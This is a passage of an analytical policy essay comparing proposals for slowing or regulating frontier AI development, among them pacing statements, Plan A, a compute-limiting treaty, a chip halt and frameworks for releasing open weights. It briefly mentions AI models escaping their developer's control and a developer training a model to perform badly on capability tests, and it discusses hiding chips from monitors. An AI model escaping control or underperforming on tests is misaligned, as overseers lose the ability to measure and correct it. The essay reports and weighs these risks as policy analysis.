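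This is wider than a leaders-only commitment because it includes Meta, whose best model was roughly two months behind in the spring, as well as all three leaders. It also includes some open-weight developers, since Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published weights. But it omits the open-weight developers that matter most for the lag. Moonshot, which has the strongest open-weight model, is not among the six. Neither are Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon, the last of which has the strongest American open-weight model.

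The omission matters less for the measures in the Accord than it would for a pause. An auditor can reduce the risk of loss of control at Anthropic whether or not Moonshot has one. Safety teams and auditors also do not slow a company much, so the six companies lose little ground to developers outside the Accord. The Accord does far less about misuse, because none of the measures Reuters describes would prevent a company, even one of the six, from publishing dangerous weights.

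Amazon's absence would be easier to fix than Moonshot's. The US government could ask Amazon to join, or Congress could pass a law that covered it. Neither can directly require a Chinese company like Moonshot to hire an auditor. They could restrict its access to American customers and chips, but that would not recall weights people had already downloaded.

### Keeping cryptographic discoveries secret

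In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back research on weaknesses that their AI systems had helped find in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026).

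The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. This is a very narrow form of restraint by leading developers alone, and Google, the third leader, is not a party to the statement.

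Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, objects to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A follower with a model of similar mathematical ability can look for the same weaknesses without stealing the leaders' results, and it knows from the joint statement that there is something to find.

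Goldwasser's objection is stronger against pausing research than against keeping the details secret. If the leaders stopped looking, a follower or a foreign government might find the next weakness first, and nobody would warn the people who rely on the system. Leaders who keep looking but withhold the details can tell the designers of a vulnerable system before anyone else, which could gain a few months. But replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years, so those months only help if the replacement begins at once, and a large replacement is hard to organise in secret.

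It would also be hard to test whether secrecy was working. When an open-weight model catches up with a withheld one, anyone can download it and measure its abilities. But if someone rediscovers one of these weaknesses, the public may not hear about it, because a spy agency or a criminal would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

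## Proposed agreements and whom they bind

No American law or company promise can oblige the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai to stop training. To restrain them, an agreement must work through the Chinese government, the supply of chips or the companies' consent. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in which of these they rely on, and some are not meant to cover developers behind the frontier.

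### Pacing the Frontier

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of 28 July 2026, binds nobody. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the tools ready in case the world needs them, but do not call for a slowdown now.

An early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind, about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. The total had reached 1,324 by the time Willison compared the summer's open letters. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape its wording, Axios reports. Senior staff at a few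 trailing developers also signed, including the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines. Still, the statement is mostly a request by people at the leading companies for help in restraining those companies, and it leaves open what would happen to trailing developers.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the statement but does not think the effort has to start worldwide. He wrote that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with", together with any countries that would follow their example. Such a pact would cover the three leaders and the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, so it would bind developers four to seven months behind the frontier from the start.

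Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how long this would delay other developers from catching up. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So Ball's starting point would make a pause last roughly four times as long as if the United States stopped alone. It might last longer, because developers elsewhere build on American and Chinese models and would get no new ones.

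Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that the statement is worded too mildly. Soares says phrases such as "strengthen oversight" let readers think ordinary precautions will be enough, when they would be useless against machines that improve themselves. Defenders usually reply that the mild wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to slow down. That is a good defence of a petition, but governments would still have to settle every difficult question, including which developers to bind.

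In September, a call published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate among themselves and outsiders could verify. The framework would bind only the leaders, so if they stopped completely, followers four months behind would probably catch up in four to eight months. The call's supporters answer that the framework isn't meant to replace government action, and that AI is moving faster than legislatures can. Their plan makes sense if governments use the months before the followers catch up to bind them too.

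### Plan A

*AI 2040* (2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which trailing developers catch up by design. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to prevent runaway automated research, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

Kokotajlo set out the plan's principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Developers would progress at a moderate pace and publish how they train their models, so other companies and countries would catch up without special help. He wants this because a few companies with armies of superhuman AIs would be dangerous even if the AIs obeyed them. The last principle is that everything should be reversible. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing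 power than before.

Under Plan A, a follower that catches up with the leaders meets the same capability limit they do, whereas in the catch-up model its arrival ends the leaders' pause. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would enforce the limit. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue training models there, and the two countries would raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s, they would hold it for some years at the level of the best human experts.

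The forecasters estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo thinks it would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

Small developers would benefit from the published research, but would have to train in monitored data centres like everyone else. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, says Plan A bans any further advanced open-weight models, so Moonshot could catch up with Anthropic but not release the weights of the resulting model. The essay objects that nearly all AI use would run on machines governments could watch, whereas open weights let a mid-sized company keep its data on its own servers.

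Kokotajlo replied that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". When a reader objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed this would probably happen eventually, but hoped defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst. The authors seem to regard the capability ceiling, which guards against loss of control, as essential, and the open-weights ban, which guards against misuse, as negotiable.

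Publishing research could make misuse easier. Another reader pointed out that new methods might make already released open-weight models dangerous. Inspectors in data centres could not stop someone from applying such a method to a downloaded model at home.

The most serious objection in the essay is that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. It describes in detail how each country could disable the other's data centres, but gives much less detail on how they would settle a dispute before that point. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job in 2031. Chinese regulators think the method is fine and American ones think it should be banned, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Kokotajlo answers that even this would be better than the present situation, in which nobody would see the research, and invites critics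 to design something better.

A commenter on the scenario imagines how a smaller dispute might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use and also slightly smarter. American officials are busy with dozens of other complaints and take weeks to contact their Indian counterparts. By then, European and American companies have copied the idea, and it stays in use because nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small change. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than half, and expects the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to benefit. That is a real danger when the plan invites more developers to the frontier, since each is another source of small disputes.

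China might also refuse the deal. The essay argues that a rising power eight months behind may not believe it needs one. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken the case for China to sign, but thinks that if China caught up, the United States would want a deal more. He also now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, since slowing American progress would slow China too. This commitment would at first bind only the leading developers, and it would have to last until China joined. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

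### A worldwide limit on training

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would stop followers where they are. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every country, and would limit how many calculations anyone could use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run, which may use only listed methods |
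| Over 10^24 | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Over 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned |

These limits would have prohibited Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost six times the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would also have exceeded it. A follower four to seven months behind could not legally train another model the size of its last one. The limit on further training covers developers that improve an existing model instead of training a new one, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Whether it would have prohibited GLM-5.3 depends on how much compute Z.ai used.

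To enforce the limits, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10^22 calculations would have to show inspectors all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site.

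A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24. Somewhat larger hidden clusters are more worrying. According to the paper, inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, but it is uncertain whether they could find 1,000. On the paper's assumptions about speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a training run as large as Kimi K2.5's in about ten weeks. The developer would also need chips for experiments, and governments might learn of the cluster from sales records or whistleblowers. Even so, a follower that wanted to cheat would have a better chance than a leader, because it needs fewer chips.

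Better training methods would gradually make a limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as Kimi K2.5 within the 10^24 limit after about 19 months, and without being monitored in less than six years. The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and intelligence work. If someone found a better method anyway, the treaty's technical director could immediately lower the limits for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that would require both the United States and China to agree.

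Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from its members. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or take stronger measures to disrupt the project. The treaty could not recall published weights, and the authors accept that people would keep using them. Removing a model's safeguards takes thousands of times less computation than the 10^22 limit, so it would remain legal and easy. The treaty would mainly reduce the risk of losing control of stronger future models, and would do much less to prevent misuse of models already released.

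Critics can fairly object that tracking researchers and inspecting privately owned computers would give governments powers they might abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. The discussion around *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026) includes the same point, that almost every disagreement over Plan A follows from whether people believe AI that powerful is coming.

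The authors concede that there is no political will for their treaty yet, and propose starting with less demanding steps such as transparency. They want governments to limit training before dangerous models exist. Once such a model exists, its use must be controlled as well as the training of its successors, which requires much closer surveillance.

### A halt on new AI chips

Knaan Harpaz's proposed halt on specialised AI chips would act at an earlier point and bind every developer that needs more of them, whether or not it has signed an agreement. It would also be easier to check than a limit on training or research. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines that print their circuits. China has a growing chip industry, so it would have to join the halt.

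A halt on chip production would not take away the chips developers already have. A follower four to seven months behind probably has enough to reach the leaders' present level, especially if it can keep renting chips. The halt would slow it more after that, when it needed larger training runs and many more experiments. Unless the leaders also promised to stop, the halt would increase their lead, because their larger clusters would last them longer. If they did promise, the halt could make the pause last considerably longer.

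A commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's scenario proposed a more drastic version, in which the United States, its allies and China would destroy many of their existing AI chips, along with the factories and the machines needed to rebuild them. The commenter estimated that if the agreement then failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to restore the industry and train advanced models again. After an ordinary pause, the race could resume at once with whatever chips had accumulated.

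Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about cheating. A secret project with 100,000 chips could gain a decisive advantage in a world that had destroyed almost all other chips, but would gain little in one full of monitored data centres. The commenter replied that spies would probably discover the project, that governments willing to blow up their own factories would bomb it, and that the hidden chips would wear out in about five years.

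The reply is reasonable for a project that needs many chips for a long time. It is less reassuring about a small group with an unusually efficient method, though such a group would threaten any agreement that relies on counting chips. A bigger obstacle is that a chip halt would restrict hospitals and ordinary businesses as well as AI developers, and a government would have to be very worried about loss of control to accept that.

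### Restricting what developers publish

Some proposals restrict the release of weights but not training. Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system in which developers would release a model only as openly as a rigorous assessment had shown to be safe. The same rule would apply to leading and trailing developers because it depends on the model. They found that safety practices vary widely across developers and countries, and that there is no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model.

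In November 2026 Z.ai, a leading developer behind the frontier, and Concordia AI jointly published a more detailed version, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The voluntary framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full. It should release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, or offer it through its own service while it considers publishing the weights. It should suspend the release of a red model.

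Tse and colleagues set a lower capability threshold for models whose weights will be public, so a closed model with filters and account checks may be acceptable when an equally capable open one is not. They want developers to test what a skilled team could get a model to do by retraining it, because such a team can remove the safeguards and republish the altered version for everyone else. Their threshold also depends on how well society is prepared. A model too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable later, once companies that make DNA screen their orders more thoroughly.

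In their framework, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for an open model that is better than the closed models, standard checks for one that is equal to them, and light checks for one well below them. A developer four to seven months behind the frontier could plausibly argue for standard or light checks.

This rule could produce the wrong result when leading developers withhold a model. An open-weight model six months behind an unreleased one might qualify for light checks even though it would be the first model with its capabilities that anyone can download. The framework's marginal-risk test, which compares a release with what people can already get, would handle this case better. In August 2026, very few people could get a model that wrote exploits as well as GLM-5.3 without registering or passing a filter, so by that test GLM-5.3's release added a good deal of risk.

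An obvious objection is that a company competing for users would judge its own models. Tse and colleagues recommend that outside auditors with full access review the most capable releases, but no one can compel a developer to hire them. The framework presents Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai never explained what would have stopped it from publishing the model.

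The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because Tse and colleagues have found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse than selling access does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission is defensible for today's models, but it leaves dangers that arise before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's models, to other agreements.

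### The case against restricting open weights

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026, rejects a ban on open weights. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. It adds that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, each is a single point of failure.

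NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run open models and publishes its own models, so it has an obvious interest. The argument is still strong for cybersecurity, where Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, but weaker for biology.

The letter and "Pacing the Frontier" are more compatible than they look, because the letter is about what developers may publish and "Pacing the Frontier" is about how fast the frontier advances. A government could slow the most advanced training and still let trailing developers publish models up to a set level. During a pause, open models would come closer to the best closed ones, which would give defenders the comparable models that the letter asks for but would also give them to attackers.

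*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues instead that restriction moves development out of sight. American and Japanese government testers learned what Z.ai's models could do partly because anyone could download them. If China's laboratories kept their best models closed, foreign governments would know less about how far behind those laboratories were, and a leaders-only pause would be harder to plan. An agreement could solve this by guaranteeing inspectors access, which a ban imposed by one country could not do. Such a ban might lead foreign developers to share their models privately.

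Astral Codex Ten takes a middle position, doubting that open weights will be sustainable in the long run but preferring to wait until that becomes clear rather than put political effort into a ban now. Waiting is risky because the first disaster may not be small.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Under phased coverage, an agreement binds each developer only once one of its models reaches a fixed level of capability, however far ahead the leaders are by then. For example, a rule might require safeguards on any model that writes exploits at least as well as Claude Mythos Preview. That rule would have applied to Anthropic in April 2026 and to Z.ai in August, before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

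A threshold that moves with the frontier might bind any developer whose best model is less than three months behind the leaders. It would never bind a developer that stays five months behind, even as that developer's models passed one dangerous capability level after another. A moving threshold is therefore a poor way to prevent misuse. It works better for rules about the newest and least understood dangers, such as the automation of AI research.

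The difference disappears if the leaders stop completely, because the frontier then stays still. A follower that was five months behind and continued at full speed would come within three months of the leaders after two months, and would have to stop there. The leaders would stay three months ahead permanently, which China would be unlikely to accept. A fixed limit at the leaders' own level would let the follower catch up before stopping. Plan A's shared ceiling would appeal to a trailing country for this reason.

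Applying a moving threshold also requires knowing where the frontier is. If the leaders keep their best models private, neither a follower nor outsiders can tell whether the follower is bound. With a fixed threshold, testing the follower's own model is enough.

A fixed level, by contrast, binds more small developers as costs fall. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that costs $100 million to train would cost about $11 million after two years and $400,000 after five, even if chip prices did not fall. One remedy is to let each obligation expire once defences are good enough, as the framework of Tse and colleagues would allow. If important software became much harder to break into, there would be less reason to restrict a model with 2026-level hacking skills. For a capability with no good defence, the rule would have to remain in force and would bind more developers over time.

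Regulators also have to decide what to measure. They can count the calculations in a training run before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict the resulting model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit capability directly, but chose computation for this reason. A restriction on publishing can use capability, because there is time to test a finished model before its weights are released. Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 badly underestimated it, so the restriction should begin somewhat below the dangerous level, and a test that finds no dangerous capability should not count as proof of safety.

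Phasing gives developers time to evade the rules. Scher and colleagues consider covering the largest data centres within 10 days and smaller ones over the following month, but warn that this would give countries more opportunity to hide chips. A company approaching a capability threshold could hurry to publish before the rule applied, or train its model to do badly on the test. Both problems are smaller if the obligation is light, such as notifying a regulator and waiting a few weeks, because a follower has much more reason to evade a rule that would stop it from training at all.

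### The proposals compared

The table leaves out the NVIDIA letter and *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which argue against restricting weights and propose no agreement to bind anyone.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Means | A follower four to seven months behind | Main harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody yet | Government work on tools for a later slowdown | Undecided | Loss of control |
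| Ball's starting point | Developers in the US and China | A pact between the two governments | Bound if it is American or Chinese | Loss of control |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework | Frontier laboratories | Negotiated promises that outsiders verify | Free, and able to catch up | Loss of control |
| Plan A | Developers in the US and China, then in other countries | Inspected data centres and a shared ceiling that rises | Catches up under inspection, but may not publish advanced weights | Loss of control and concentration of power |
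| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Everyone in member countries, with pressure on the rest | Limits on computation, chips and research | Stops at once | Loss of control |
| Halt on new AI chips | Anyone who needs more chips | Control of chip factories | Can use the chips it has, then slows | Loss of control |
| Tiered release | Developers that adopt the standard | Safety assessment before weights are published | Depends on the model's assessed risk | Misuse |
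| Tse and colleagues' framework | Developers that adopt it | Three release zones | Standard or light checks, unless the model crosses a danger line | Misuse |
| Fixed capability threshold | Every developer that crosses it | Tests before release or further training | Bound some months after the leaders | Misuse |
| Moving threshold | Developers close to the frontier | Comparison with the best models | Free while the leaders advance | New dangers at the frontier |
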